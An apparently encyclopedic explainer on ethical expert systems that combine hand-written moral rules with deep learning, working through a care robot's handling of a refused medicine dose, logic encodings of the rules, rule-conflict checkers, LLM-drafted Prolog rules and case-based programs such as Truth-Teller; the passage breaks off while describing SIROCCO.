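# Ethical expert systems that combine hand-written rules with deep learning

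## The parts of an ethical expert system and what deep learning adds

An expert system is a computer program that answers questions in one field by applying written rules to stored facts. An ethical expert system applies moral rules to the facts of a case to work out what someone may or should do. Most of these programs are research prototypes, and none is the standard.

A hybrid ethical expert system has four parts. The *rule base* is a set of if-then rules that people write and can read and amend. The *database* stores facts that hold across situations (such as what a missed dose of a given drug does), a log of past events, and past cases with people's judgements on them. The *inference engine* matches the rules to the facts and derives conclusions. The *learned component*, usually a neural network or a language model, supplies the facts of the current situation, such as what a person just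 said and whether she seemed to understand. Programmers had the first three parts working in the 1970s, and deep learning adds the fourth.

### MYCIN and the cost of writing everything down

The classic early example of an expert system is MYCIN, a medical program that a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on which drug to give a patient with a bacterial infection. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* defines an expert system as a program that solves complex problems at an expert's level, in a way people can understand, and that takes in new knowledge easily. In his foreword to the group's book, Allen Newell called MYCIN a pure rule-based system and said it had all the features that later became clichés of the type.

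One of its rules is roughly that if the culture came from the blood, and the organism is a gram-negative rod that lives without oxygen and entered through the gut, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that the organism is a bacteroides. Someone entered the 0.9 as 9 out of 10 when the program prompted for a degree of certainty.

The inference engine chained such rules together, mostly backward. To determine whether C was true, it searched for a rule that concluded C. If that rule required B, and another rule derived B from A, the program prompted the physician to enter whether A was true. The physician answered from laboratory results or bedside observations, so MYCIN could reason from a trained person's report without examining the patient itself.

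Getting the rules into the system was the slow part. In *Knowledge Engineering* the Stanford group describe how a specialist in infectious disease told a programmer, the "knowledge engineer", which rules to add or change. The engineer made the changes and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken. If something had, the engineer went back to the specialist. Otherwise the specialist tried new cases until one went wrong, and they started over. The group came to see the slowness of this process as one of the key problems in building an expert system. Writing each rule without looking at the rest also proved harder than they had assumed. Some specialists wanted to see similar rules first, largely to decide how much weight to give the new one, and some rules came out right only once the specialist knew how the engine would use them. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, a University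 of Calgary course text, it was also difficult to trace a wrong conclusion back to the faulty rule, and the group wrote a second program, TEIRESIAS, partly to help with that.

The other problem was missing knowledge at the edge of the field. DENDRAL, an older Stanford program that helped chemists work out the structure of organic molecules, at first kept its atomic weights in the program code, in a function that received "carbon" and returned 12. The programmers had put in only the facts they expected to need, and new test cases kept revealing gaps. They moved such facts into separate tables, which made each gap quick to fill once somebody noticed it, and this is still the main reason to keep a database apart from the engine. Expert systems also need some common sense that no specialist thinks to mention. Without it, they fail on cases outside their field, a weakness engineers call brittleness.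 Given a patient with a broken hip, a program like MYCIN either finds no rule that applies or, worse, applies its infection rules anyway, because nothing in the program marks the case as foreign to it.

A moral rule base also has both problems. Someone has to get the rules from nurses, ethicists or lawyers who may never have put them into words. And a rule about refusing medicine doesn't cover a resident who refuses to let her son into the room.

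### Machine ethics and its three approaches

Ethical expert systems are part of machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave acceptably toward people and other machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) describes the field as a combination of computer science and moral philosophy, with publications that range from theoretical essays to prototypes.

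The philosopher James Moor's 2006 distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents helps to place the expert system. An *implicit ethical agent* behaves acceptably because its designers built it to, with no moral premises in its software. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cash machine, which pays out the right sum although no line of its code is about honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* has moral premises in its program and uses them to decide. Moor also had a lower level for machines that merely have moral effects, such as a factory robot that takes a worker's job, and a higher one for full ethical agents, so far only humans.

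In Moor's terms, a pill dispenser that locks after one dose is an implicit ethical agent, while a robot that applies a written rule about refusals to decide whether to call a nurse is an explicit one. Every ethical expert system is explicit by construction, because anyone can open the rule base and find the ethical premise. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines a moral agent and that his levels do not distinguish between techniques. This makes it hard to classify an end-to-end model, which learns to go straight from a description to a moral verdict. Such a model can print a moral principle on request, but nobody can check by reading the program whether that principle produced the verdict.

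Both surveys classify techniques using a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a *top-down* approach, people translate a moral theory or code of conduct into rules a program can apply. The program's behaviour is then predictable, but the translation can lose or distort the original meaning. In a *bottom-up* approach, the program learns from examples, such as thousands of descriptions of actions that people have labelled acceptable or unacceptable. It can then answer cases nobody foresaw, but it may have learned the wrong pattern, and the reasons for its answers are hard to extract. The most debated example is Delphi, a 2021 neural model that answers everyday moral questions. Zhong and colleagues report that users could change its answers by rewording the question. A *hybrid* approach combines top-down and bottom-up methods.

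Top-down work has dominated. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight publication databases, followed up related work by hand, and found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Most took a top-down approach, a little under 25% were hybrids, and only about 10% of the papers relied on learning techniques alone. Counting the entries in the newer survey's overview of decision methods gives 32 top-down, 12 bottom-up and 8 hybrid, with one paper listed twice. Twenty-five of the top-down entries use some form of logic.

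These figures are weak evidence of a trend. Zhong and colleagues say they aimed for a representative picture rather than a complete one. They also class case-based reasoning, where a program compares a new case with stored old ones, as bottom-up, while the 2020 survey treats it as top-down. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine Ethics*, point out that reviews of the field up to 2020 tend to leave out reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The 2020 survey includes a couple of such systems, but its share for learning is probably still low. A count of papers also measures what researchers chose to publish, which is a poor guide to what works.

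Most of the hybrids use learning or stored examples to help answer the moral question itself, whereas the four-part design leaves the moral rules to people and uses learning to establish the facts. Three of the eight on the newer list use inductive logic programming, a method that learns readable rules from examples, to derive moral rules from cases that people have judged. Another uses a neural network to sort actions into moral and immoral ones. A care robot for older people compares the situation with stored expert knowledge to decide when to bend a rule.

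The older systems were weakest here. Only 27% of the machines in the 2020 survey processed their input automatically. For about three in four, a person had to prepare the case by hand, much as the physician did for MYCIN, and some 36% took cases already written out in logic. Five years later, Zhong and colleagues still count the need to encode all relevant information by hand among the main hurdles for logic-based systems. A clinician can prepare cases for an adviser that sits on their desk, but a robot alone with a patient has nobody to do this for it.

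### What the learned component does

A neural network takes in an image, a sound or a sentence as a list of numbers and processes it in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function to the next layer. The last layer produces scores, for example one for "the person is taking the cup" and one for "the person is pushing it away". Training sets the weights by measuring, for each of many labelled examples, how far the output is from the label and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. "Deep" learning uses networks with many layers. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Given the transcript of a conversation followed by the question "Did the resident understand what happens if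 she skips the dose?", it assigns a probability to every possible next word, including "yes" and "no". Developers usually train it further on instructions and good answers so that it responds to the question instead of just continuing the text.

Nobody in this process has to write down what a refusal looks like, which nobody has managed to do. A rule that a person refuses if she says "no" would wrongly count "no, I don't mind" and miss "maybe after lunch", "those make me dizzy" and a closed mouth. A programmer could add exceptions, but "maybe after lunch" can be a refusal from one resident and a sincere plan from another, depending on what each of them did yesterday. Recognizing a refusal from camera images is even harder. The camera records a grid of brightness values, and the same hand pushing away the same cup produces a completely different grid when the lamp is on or the chair has moved.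 People recognize refusals all day without being able to state how, so a knowledge engineer can learn little from asking them. There are plenty of examples, though, which a network can be trained on.

Moral rules are easier to write by hand because hospitals, professions and legislatures have long written them down, and people who disagree about a written rule can at least see what they disagree about. This is the basic case for writing the moral rules by hand and using deep learning for other parts of the system.

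### A refused dose

If a care robot in a residential home offers a resident a dose of her medicine and she refuses, the robot can accept the refusal or notify a nurse. Accepting the refusal respects her right to decide about her own body but may leave her ill. Notifying a nurse protects her health, but it overrides her refusal at least a little and takes up the nurse's time.

Five predicates describe the case. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of something. For example, `competent(resident)` is true if this resident is competent.

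| Predicate | True when | Kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| `refuses` | the resident turns down the dose | situation fact |
| `competent` | she is able to make this decision for herself | situation fact |
| `informed` | she understands what the dose is for and what may follow if she misses it | situation fact |
| `serious_harm` | missing this dose would do her serious harm | standing fact |
| `repeated_refusal` | she has turned down the same medicine before | past events in the log |

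A situation fact concerns the case at hand, and the robot has to find it out on the spot. Somebody can enter standing facts in advance because they hold across situations.

Two of the four parts, the rule base and the database, are ready before the robot enters the room. Clinicians, ethicists and the home's managers have agreed on the rules that connect the five predicates to the two actions. The database contains the effects of missed doses, entered by a pharmacist, and a record of every dose the robot has offered.

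Now the resident turns her head and says, "Not today, they make me dizzy." The learned component converts the sound and picture into values for `refuses`, `informed` and `competent`. `refuses` is fairly easy to determine here. For `informed` and `competent`, the component has only a few sentences and her face as evidence, and the remark about dizziness settles neither. The database then supplies `serious_harm` from the entry for this drug, and `repeated_refusal` from the log of the past days.

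Once the five values are set, the inference engine finds the rules whose conditions hold and derives one of the two actions. It can also list the rules and facts it used, so a nurse who doubts the result can see whether to question the rule, the pharmacist's entry or the reading of the conversation. The engine cannot check those facts against what happened in the room. If the learned component reported `informed` because the resident nodded politely at a warning she had not heard, the engine will apply a sound rule to a false fact.

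The robot then carries out the action, and the system adds a line to the log. If the resident refuses again tomorrow in the same words, `repeated_refusal` will be true, and the result may be different.

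## Writing ethical principles as rules

A robot cannot apply the principle "respect her autonomy" directly, because it doesn't specify which facts to check or what action to take. To turn a principle into a rule, people choose predicates for the parts a robot can check and state which combinations of predicates lead to which actions. Then they add exceptions and rank the rules in case two apply at once.

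### From two principles to three rules

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how a team can turn ethical principles into rules for a care robot. In adult care, they break dignity down into everyday instructions: use the person's preferred title, let her make her own tea if she wants to, leave doors open so that she can get around, help her put on religious dress. The team first lists the relevant principles and writes a simple preliminary rule wherever one applies to something the robot can do. It then asks carers, lawyers and others what could go wrong, looks for conflicts, and adds exceptions to the rule. Since an exception can raise new concerns, the team takes the amended rule back to the same people until they have no further concerns.

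For the refused dose, the principles are respect for the resident's autonomy and the prevention of harm. The preliminary rule might be "when the resident refuses, accept the refusal". A carer would object that some residents have advanced dementia, which brings in `competent`. A lawyer might add that a refusal means little if the resident doesn't know what the medicine is for, hence `informed`. Then a pharmacist points out that a clear-headed and well-informed person can still refuse insulin, and the team adds `serious_harm`. The result is three rules:

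- **R1:** Accept the refusal if the resident refuses, is competent and is informed.
- **R2:** Notify the nurse if the resident refuses and missing the dose would do her serious harm. R2 overrides R1.
- **R3:** Notify the nurse if the resident refuses and is not known to be both competent and informed.

In simple logic, with ∧ for "and" and an arrow from the conditions to the action, they look like this:

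```
R1:  refuses ∧ competent ∧ informed  →  accept_refusal
R2:  refuses ∧ serious_harm  →  notify_nurse        (R2 overrides R1)
R3:  refuses ∧ not known (competent ∧ informed)  →  notify_nurse
```

Once the resident has refused, the other three predicates can combine in eight ways. The robot accepts the refusal in only one of them, when she is competent and informed and no serious harm would follow. In the other seven, it notifies the nurse. R1 and R2 conflict when a competent, informed resident refuses a vital drug, so the team has to rank them. R2 and R3 can apply together but lead to the same action, and R1 and R3 never apply together.

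The team has made moral choices at every step. R2 reports a competent woman's private decision to a nurse, although it does not force the drug on her. Someone has to decide how much harm counts as serious. `competent` and `informed` cover only part of autonomy, since a resident can be both and still refuse because her daughter told her to. Townsend and colleagues accept this limit, writing that a set of privacy rules need capture only certain features of respect for privacy that matter in the setting.

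### Default rules with exceptions

R1 is a default rule, which holds unless a stated exception applies. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, take ethical rules in general to be of this kind and recommend logic programming for writing them. In answer set programming, the variety they use, a rule has the form

H ← A₁, …, Aₘ, not Aₘ₊₁, …, not Aₙ

H is true if A₁ to Aₘ are true and the program can safely assume that the rest are false. The word `not` therefore means "the program cannot derive this". That suits R3, which should apply whenever nobody has established that the resident is competent, even if nobody has shown that she isn't. The three rules become four lines, in which `:-` stands for "if" and a comma for "and":

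```
accept_refusal :- refuses, competent, informed, not serious_harm.
notify_nurse   :- refuses, serious_harm.
notify_nurse   :- refuses, not competent.
notify_nurse   :- refuses, not informed.
```

The condition `not serious_harm` in the top line gives R2 priority over R1. R3 needs two lines, one for a resident who is not competent and one for a resident who is not informed.

A nurse can learn to read this in a few minutes. To add an exception, the rule writer adds a condition to one line and may also add a new line for what should happen instead. Default rules still produce a decision when facts are missing, but the decision isn't always safe. If the learned component outputs nothing about competence, the robot notifies the nurse. But if the pharmacist forgot to enter the drug, the program can't derive `serious_harm`, and the robot accepts the refusal. Since `not` can lead to a safe action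 in one line and an unsafe one in another, the rule writer has to check what happens when the fact in each condition is missing.

This encoding handles degrees of harm poorly. It classifies harm only as serious or not serious, so a drug just below the threshold is treated the same as a vitamin. It also relies on its author to settle conflicts between rules. If R1 applied unless the robot notified the nurse, and R2 applied unless the robot accepted the refusal, the program would have two answer sets (consistent sets of conclusions) and no reason to prefer either.

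Those who write such rules usually prefer the word "unless" to program code. In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) discuss a case very close to the refused dose. One of their rules is that when a user refuses a non-critical medicine, the robot does not give it, unless she has reached a maximum number of refusals, in which case it reports this to a human supervisor. They chose "when A then B unless C" over "if A and not C then B" on the advice of lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and because it stays readable with several exceptions. R1 to R3 do not use `repeated_refusal`, but a home that wanted the nurse to hear about the fifth refused vitamin could add it to R1 as another exception.

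The word "unless" can be ambiguous in a rule. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a healthcare robot that opens the curtains on request unless the user is undressed. If she is undressed, it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. Earlier formalizations treated "unless" as an inclusive "or". On that reading, "open the curtains unless she is undressed" is satisfied when the robot opens the curtains, when the user is undressed, or both, so the rule allows the robot to open them while she is undressed. The paper follows the advice to rewrite such rules as if–then–else, which specifies the response to each condition.

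### Weighing duties

Another way to encode ethics starts from W. D. Ross's 1930 theory. Ross held that we have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. He listed fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice. He did not rank them, so anyone who programs the theory must supply fixed priorities or weights.

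Dyoub and colleagues describe two programs that use weights. MedEthEx gives advice on dilemmas in medicine, and EthEl reminds an older patient to take her medication. For each possible action, such a program multiplies how far the action satisfies or violates each duty by that duty's weight, adds up the results, and prefers the action with the highest total:

score(action) = Σ weight(duty) × satisfaction(duty, action)

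In an example with invented numbers, accepting the patient's refusal of a dose scores +2 on autonomy, and notifying the nurse scores −1. Accepting scores −1 on preventing harm for a vitamin and −3 for insulin, while notifying scores +1 and +3. Preventing harm has weight 1 and autonomy has weight *w*. For insulin, accepting totals 2*w* − 3 and notifying totals 3 − *w*, so the robot accepts only if *w* is above 2. For the vitamin, it accepts only if *w* is above ⅔. Any weight between ⅔ and 2 therefore gives the same results as R1 and R2 for these two drugs. But nobody has a way to measure *w*, and for a drug halfway between them, where accepting scores −2 on preventing harm and notifying scores +2, the robot notifies the nurse if *w* is 1 and accepts the refusal if *w* is 1.5.

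Unlike default rules, weights can express that a little more harm counts a little more. They also give an answer to every case for which someone has supplied the scores, including cases the authors never discussed. Priorities are easier to explain but cruder. Townsend and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that even the ranking that seems most obvious, harm prevention above autonomy, goes wrong when the harm is negligible and the infringement of autonomy is grave.

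A deeper problem is adding the factors at all. The 2025 paper cites the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued in 1988 that the factors in a moral case mostly do not make separate contributions that can be added up. The case of the refused dose supports his view. If a resident has no idea what the tablet is for, her refusal loses most of its moral force, however firmly she refuses. R1 handles this correctly by requiring both `competent` and `informed`. A weighted sum that scored them separately would let a high score on one make up for the absence of the other.

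### Deontic logic and a Kantian program

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O{A | B} means that A is obligatory in context B. An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permissible if it is not forbidden. The four program lines above name an action but don't specify whether the robot must take it or only may. Deontic logic requires the author to decide. R2 is clearly an obligation, O{notify_nurse | refuses ∧ serious_harm}. R1 could be an obligation or a permission. When a competent resident declines a vitamin, the robot may be free to mention it to the nurse, or it may have a duty to leave her alone. Deontic logic also separates what ought to happen from what does happen, so a program can represent that the robot ought to have notified the nurse but did not.

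According to Dyoub and colleagues, deontic logics suit ethical systems with well-defined permissions and prohibitions, but not theories that judge an action by its consequences. They describe an early project by Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello in which two artificial agents are in charge of two patients, one on life support and one on very costly pain medication. The researchers formalized several candidate codes of ethics. Under the harshest code, the agents end the life support to obtain organs for five other people and delay the pain medication. Under the most benevolent code, they do neither. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, derived what followed from each code so that people could choose between them before any agent acted on one.

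In that project the duties were inputs. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, derives them from a single principle, Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law. It tells people to act only on principles that they could at the same time will everyone to act on. Kant called such a personal principle a maxim. Singh represents a maxim as a triple (C, A, G): in circumstances C, do act A for goal G. In one example, C is being short of money, A is promising to repay a loan without meaning to, and G is getting cash the easy way. The formalization has four main steps:

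1. A person wills a maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, she does A.
2. The maxim is effective if G comes about exactly when she wills it.
3. It is not universalizable if it stops being effective once everybody wills it.
4. If a maxim is not universalizable, acting on it is forbidden.

The last step is an axiom, which Singh added in about 100 lines of code to an existing implementation of deontic logic in the theorem prover Isabelle. The axiom also needs a condition that the circumstances must not already contain the act or the goal, as they do in "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Without this condition the axiom contradicts itself, a problem Singh had not found discussed in the philosophical literature.

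The main demonstration is about lies and jokes. Singh defines a lie as a maxim whose act is knowingly saying something false and whose goal requires that somebody believe it. She assumes that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. The liar's goal would therefore fail if everyone willed the maxim, and Isabelle proves that lying is forbidden. A joke also involves a knowing falsehood, but its goal doesn't require anyone to believe it, and Isabelle proves that joking is permissible. Because each maxim includes a goal, the system can distinguish lies from jokes without the exception that a rule against saying false things would need.

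Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, one of which requires that obligations never contradict each other. Her version passes all eight, a 1976 formalization by Moshe Kroy passes two, and the bare deontic logic passes none. Because she developed her version against these tests, its perfect score shows that it does what she intended but is not independent evidence that it is morally reliable.

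The hard part is translating a situation into a maxim, which someone has to do before the system can prove anything. That person must decide which circumstances belong in the maxim. A liar called John Doe could include his own name, so that his maxim covers only people called John Doe who lie for money. This maxim passes the universal-law test, because hardly anyone else has the name and people would go on believing what they hear. Singh regards this as a limitation and leaves finding rules of thumb for morally relevant circumstances to future work. The care robot would face this problem immediately. Its maxim might be "when a resident refuses a dose, I will accept, to respect her decision", which does not defeat itself if everyone acts on it. R2 settles whether `serious_harm` belongs among the circumstances, but the universal-law test does not. Singh's system also rules out contradictory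 obligations, so it cannot represent a robot with a duty to accept the refusal and an equally binding duty not to. Ross's theory allows this kind of conflict, which nurses would recognize.

### Gaps, contradictions and multiplying exceptions

In the 2022 process, users, carers, health workers, advocacy groups, lawyers, ethicists and developers write the rules together. The 2025 paper adds that they should imagine not knowing what position they will hold, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who might turn out to be the resident, the nurse or the manager has less reason to favour any one of them.

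A set of rules can be faulty even when people have agreed on each rule separately, and software can do part of the checking. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives "when … unless …" rules an exact logical form that standard solvers can process. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that checks such rule sets for five faults. Two are vacuous conflicts, where a rule can never apply without some rule being broken, and situational conflicts, where two rules clash only in certain circumstances. The other three are redundant rules, sets that are too restrictive, and insufficient sets, which allow unwanted behaviour.

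Situational conflicts are the easiest to overlook. In the tool's example, the smoke alarm goes off while a person is lying on the floor and hasn't agreed to a call to the emergency services. The rules about falls and smoke each look sensible, and they contradict each other only when both things happen. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) revises the rules for an assistive robot, ALMI, to repair this kind of conflict. The revised rules still require a call for support after a smoke alarm but restrict emergency calls after a fall. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) has a similar case in which a patient whose assessed risk is high asks for privacy and wants the system to stop monitoring her vital signs.

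In the care home example, a checker would find the conflict between R1 and R2 if the rule writers had forgotten to rank them. It would also report a rule about refused insulin as redundant, since R2 already covers it. Insufficiency is harder to detect. For example, R1 to R3 allow the robot to hide the tablet in the resident's yoghurt, but a program can show this only after someone has thought of that behaviour and entered it as unwanted. For the same reason, Townsend and colleagues say that their 2025 method provides a way to add exceptions but no assurance that all of them have been found.

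Rules always need another exception, because a predicate only approximates what people care about and will eventually give the wrong answer. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of a surgeon. A rule against causing harm forbids cutting into a willing patient, so somebody has to add an exception for surgery. The next cases might be a surgeon who operates to collect the fee, or a patient who agreed because nobody told her about the alternatives. Each new exception usually needs a new predicate, and each yes-or-no predicate doubles the number of possible situations, so five predicates give 32 and twenty give more than a million. Exceptions also acquire exceptions, as with the distressed user behind the curtains. According to *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), the same nested rule can be written in several logically equivalent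 ways, which makes it harder to analyse. Translating all exceptions into plain conditions helps with this, but makes the rules harder for a carer to read.

Olson, building on Singh, tries to stop the rule base from growing by judging an act together with its purpose. Fatally cutting a rival applicant to get a job is impermissible because, if everyone removed rivals this way, the murderer could not count on living to keep the job. Cutting a willing patient to save her life still works when everyone does it, so surgery needs no exception. But the result depends on how the act is described. Olson admits that "destroys a collection of cells" is also a true description of the murder, and under that description it might pass. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, even when the rule base has a single principle. Dyoub and colleagues think experts can hardly write detailed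 rules for all situations, so they want a program to learn the missing ones from judged cases.

### The particularist objection

Some philosophers think the list of exceptions has no end. According to moral particularism, defended most prominently by Jonathan Dancy, no finite set of principles captures morality, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it in another. The fact that someone would enjoy an act is normally a reason to do it, but if she would be enjoying another person's humiliation, her enjoyment makes the act worse. If any feature can count for or against an act depending on the other features, an author can't complete a rule by adding exceptions, because some further detail could reverse each exception. Kagan's argument against adding up factors supports a similar conclusion, although one can accept it and still believe in principles.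 Particularists think a careful judge looks at the whole case instead of consulting a list of principles.

The usual reply to the objection that rules can't capture morality is that a machine with a narrow job doesn't need rules that do. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) argues that ethicists are likely to agree in many of the areas where people will use autonomous machines, and on the kinds of action such machines will take. On this view, the objection holds for ethics as a whole but doesn't matter for a robot that only delivers medicine in one room.

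The reply is mostly convincing for the refused dose, more because the robot can do so little than because ethicists agree. A resident may refuse because she is fasting, because the robot woke her, or because the tablets remind her of her late husband. These refusals differ morally, as a particularist would insist, but the robot can only accept or notify, and one of the two is tolerable in nearly every such case. Under R3, the robot refers doubtful cases to a person, which takes up the nurse's time. The reply fails when a case falls outside the field and the program doesn't detect it. Suppose the resident refuses because she has just swallowed a whole box of the same tablets. She is competent, she knows what the dose is for, and missing it would do her no harm, so R1 applies and the robot accepts her refusal and leaves.

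### Drafting rules with a language model

Hospitals and care homes already have written policies, and a language model can turn them into rules much faster than a knowledge engineer can. *NeSy-RAG* (Gann and Gertz, 2026) does this for question answering. It splits documents into short passages. For each relevant passage, a language model writes a small module in Prolog, a logic programming language, keeping facts about the user separate from the rules. Each rule stays linked to its source passage. To answer a question, the model composes a query from the available rules, and a Prolog engine runs it. If a fact about the user is missing, the system asks for it. If the user can't answer, the system tries both "true" and "false" and reports that it needs more information only if the results differ.

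One passage in their test reads, in substance, that people who don't claim marriage allowance, and who were born before 6 April 1935 or have a partner who was, may be able to claim married couple's allowance. The core of the module is:

```
eligible_for_married_couples_allowance :-
    claims_marriage_allowance(false),
    born_before_6_april_1935(true).
```

Gann and Gertz tested the system on 8,276 questions about text from the UK government website, using a small language model, gpt-oss:20b. It answered 61.1% correctly. Without Prolog, the same model answered 42.8% correctly and a stronger model 53.7%, though both also had to request missing information. A system trained on this kind of question gets 77.9%, but it receives the user's information from the start. The rules helped most when missing information was never supplied. In those cases, the Prolog version correctly reported that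 it needed more information 61% of the time, compared with 19% for the same model alone. It still answered yes or no in about a third of them. When the right answer was yes, it wrongly reported that it needed more information 31% of the time, probably because the model had written unnecessary conditions into the rules. Another 2.2% of all runs failed because the Prolog was invalid.

These questions are about benefits and taxes, where the text often states the conditions outright, while moral policies are usually vaguer. A larger model may do better, but Gann and Gertz have not tried one. About four in ten answers were wrong, so someone should read such a draft before loading it into a care robot. The system has no step for human review, but it links each rule to its passage, so a reviewer can compare the two. Dyoub and colleagues hold that a consensus of ethicists should approve any ethical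 rules a program generates.

The marriage allowance module shows why a reviewer should check each rule against its source passage. The passage describes who "may be able to" claim. The model changed this to "eligible" and added a rule that everyone else is not eligible, because its instructions were to write the negative of each rule as well. The added rule may be correct tax law, but it isn't in the passage. If a care home's policy includes the sentence "staff should respect a competent resident's refusal", a model with the same instructions could add that staff need not respect the refusal of a resident who is not competent. The line would be valid Prolog with a link to a real sentence in the policy, and a clinician would have to notice that the sentence doesn't support it.

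## The database of facts and past events

R2 requires the robot to notify the nurse when missing the dose would seriously harm the resident. The database, rather than the rule, lists the drugs for which that is true. It holds three kinds of record: standing facts, a log of past events, and precedents, which are past cases with the moral judgement somebody made on each.

### Standing facts, logged events and precedents

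A standing fact enters a decision as a condition in a rule, and a logged event usually enters through a fact that the inference engine derives from it. Both can be short lines of code. Words with a capital letter stand for any person, drug or day:

```
harmful_to_miss(resident_12, insulin).
refused(resident_12, vitamin_d, 3).

serious_harm     :- offered(Person, Drug, Today), harmful_to_miss(Person, Drug).
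repeated_refusal :- offered(Person, Drug, Today), refused(Person, Drug, Day), Day < Today.
```

The pharmacist enters the top line, which names the resident as well as the drug because missing a blood thinner, for example, is more dangerous for someone with a mechanical heart valve than for most others who take it. When the robot offers resident 12 her insulin, the engine derives `serious_harm`, and R2 applies. Larger projects organize such facts in an ontology, a formal vocabulary of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. *ApplE* (2025) presents one for applied ethics, with separate modules for ethical theory and for the context of an event, so that people can extend either without changing the core.

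The engine derives `repeated_refusal` from the refusal on day 3 as soon as the robot offers vitamin D again, so nobody has to enter it. If the home later decides that only three refusals within a week should count, it changes one line, and the new definition also applies to old events. This works only because the log contains each refusal with its date. A running total would be smaller, but it would lose the dates.

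The log also preserves the learned component's mistakes. If the component classifies "not now, I'm on the phone" as a refusal, the robot may handle that offer badly, and the false entry then makes `repeated_refusal` true at every later offer of the same drug until somebody deletes the entry.

A precedent contains a whole case and a verdict. "She refused her vitamin on day 3, and the robot accepted" describes an event, which becomes a precedent when somebody judges that accepting was right. A program can then compare new cases with it and propose the same verdict for a close match. Deciding moral problems by comparison with settled cases is called casuistry. Medical ethicists revived it in the 1980s, and programmers soon tried to automate parts of it.

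### How Truth-Teller compares two cases

*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. Someone first encodes each case by hand, recording who has to decide, who would hear the truth, who else it would affect, how these people are related, what the options are, and the reasons for each. The program has a catalogue of about 80 relationships, such as family member or customer, and a tree of reasons with fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm at the top. Each reason also has labels for how critical the consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it.

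In one case Victor, a young lawyer, has a client who needs a complex transaction he has never handled. Should he tell the client? In another, Terry coaches a children's baseball team and discovers in mid-season that his star player is three months over the age limit. Truth-Teller compares the two in four phases:

1. **Alignment.** The program pairs similar reasons. Victor's client has a right to know about his inexperience, and Terry's opponents have a claim to a game played by the rules. Both reasons come under fairness. Terry's reason to set children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case.
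2. **Qualification.** It marks some reasons as stronger than others. Fairness is stronger in Victor's case, because a lawyer has a higher duty to a client than a coach has to the other teams' players.
3. **Marshaling.** It assigns the pair to one of five types of comparison and selects the points that suit the type.
4. **Interpretation.** It turns the selected points into a few paragraphs of English.

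Truth-Teller produces an argument that Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth, then an argument that Terry does. It doesn't choose between the arguments or recommend an action to either man.

Truth-Teller compares the strength of reasons without using numbers. One reason is stronger than another if its consequences are more critical. It is also stronger if it ranks higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and lower on none. If each ranks higher on something, neither is stronger. Sometimes the program does not weigh two cases against each other. For example, it compares Victor's case with one in which a murderer asks Josh for the address of Josh's neighbour Judy, the murderer's only surviving ex-wife. Because a life is at stake only in Josh's case, the program labels the two cases difficult to compare and lists the reasons in each separately.

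McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade the program's comparisons of 20 randomly selected pairs of cases as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. They mixed in two comparisons written by a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor, without telling the ethicists which ones they were. On a scale from 1 to 10, the program averaged 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. The human comparisons averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8, although two of the program's comparisons scored higher than the weaker human one on all three measures. When the ethicists graded as a set five comparisons of Victor's case with other cases, the program's scores rose to between 6.7 and 7.0.

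The program therefore performed about as well as a passable student. McLaren and Ashley acknowledge that two human texts are too few for a fair comparison, and those texts were about different pairs of cases from the program's. Also, one of the five graders was Carson Strong, whose procedure for casuistry the program was eventually meant to support. Several graders objected that Truth-Teller's output never covers what would change if the facts were different. They also questioned some of its pairings, such as treating professional status and money as the same kind of benefit.

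### How SIROCCO finds relevant cases

A person has to choose the two cases that Truth-Teller compares. A robot with a new case and several hundred old ones first has to find the relevant old ones. McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, did this for engineering ethics, using cases from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States. NSPE created its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 and says the board has now issued more than 650 opinions.

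The board applies a code of ethics whose principles are too open-ended to work as rules. For instance, an engineer must protect public safety, but no definition covers everything this may require. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, proposes to define such a principle by its instances, as one can explain "citrus fruit" by pointing to lemons and oranges. When the board explains an opinion, it links the principle to particular facts of the case, and SIROCCO stores these links along with the facts.

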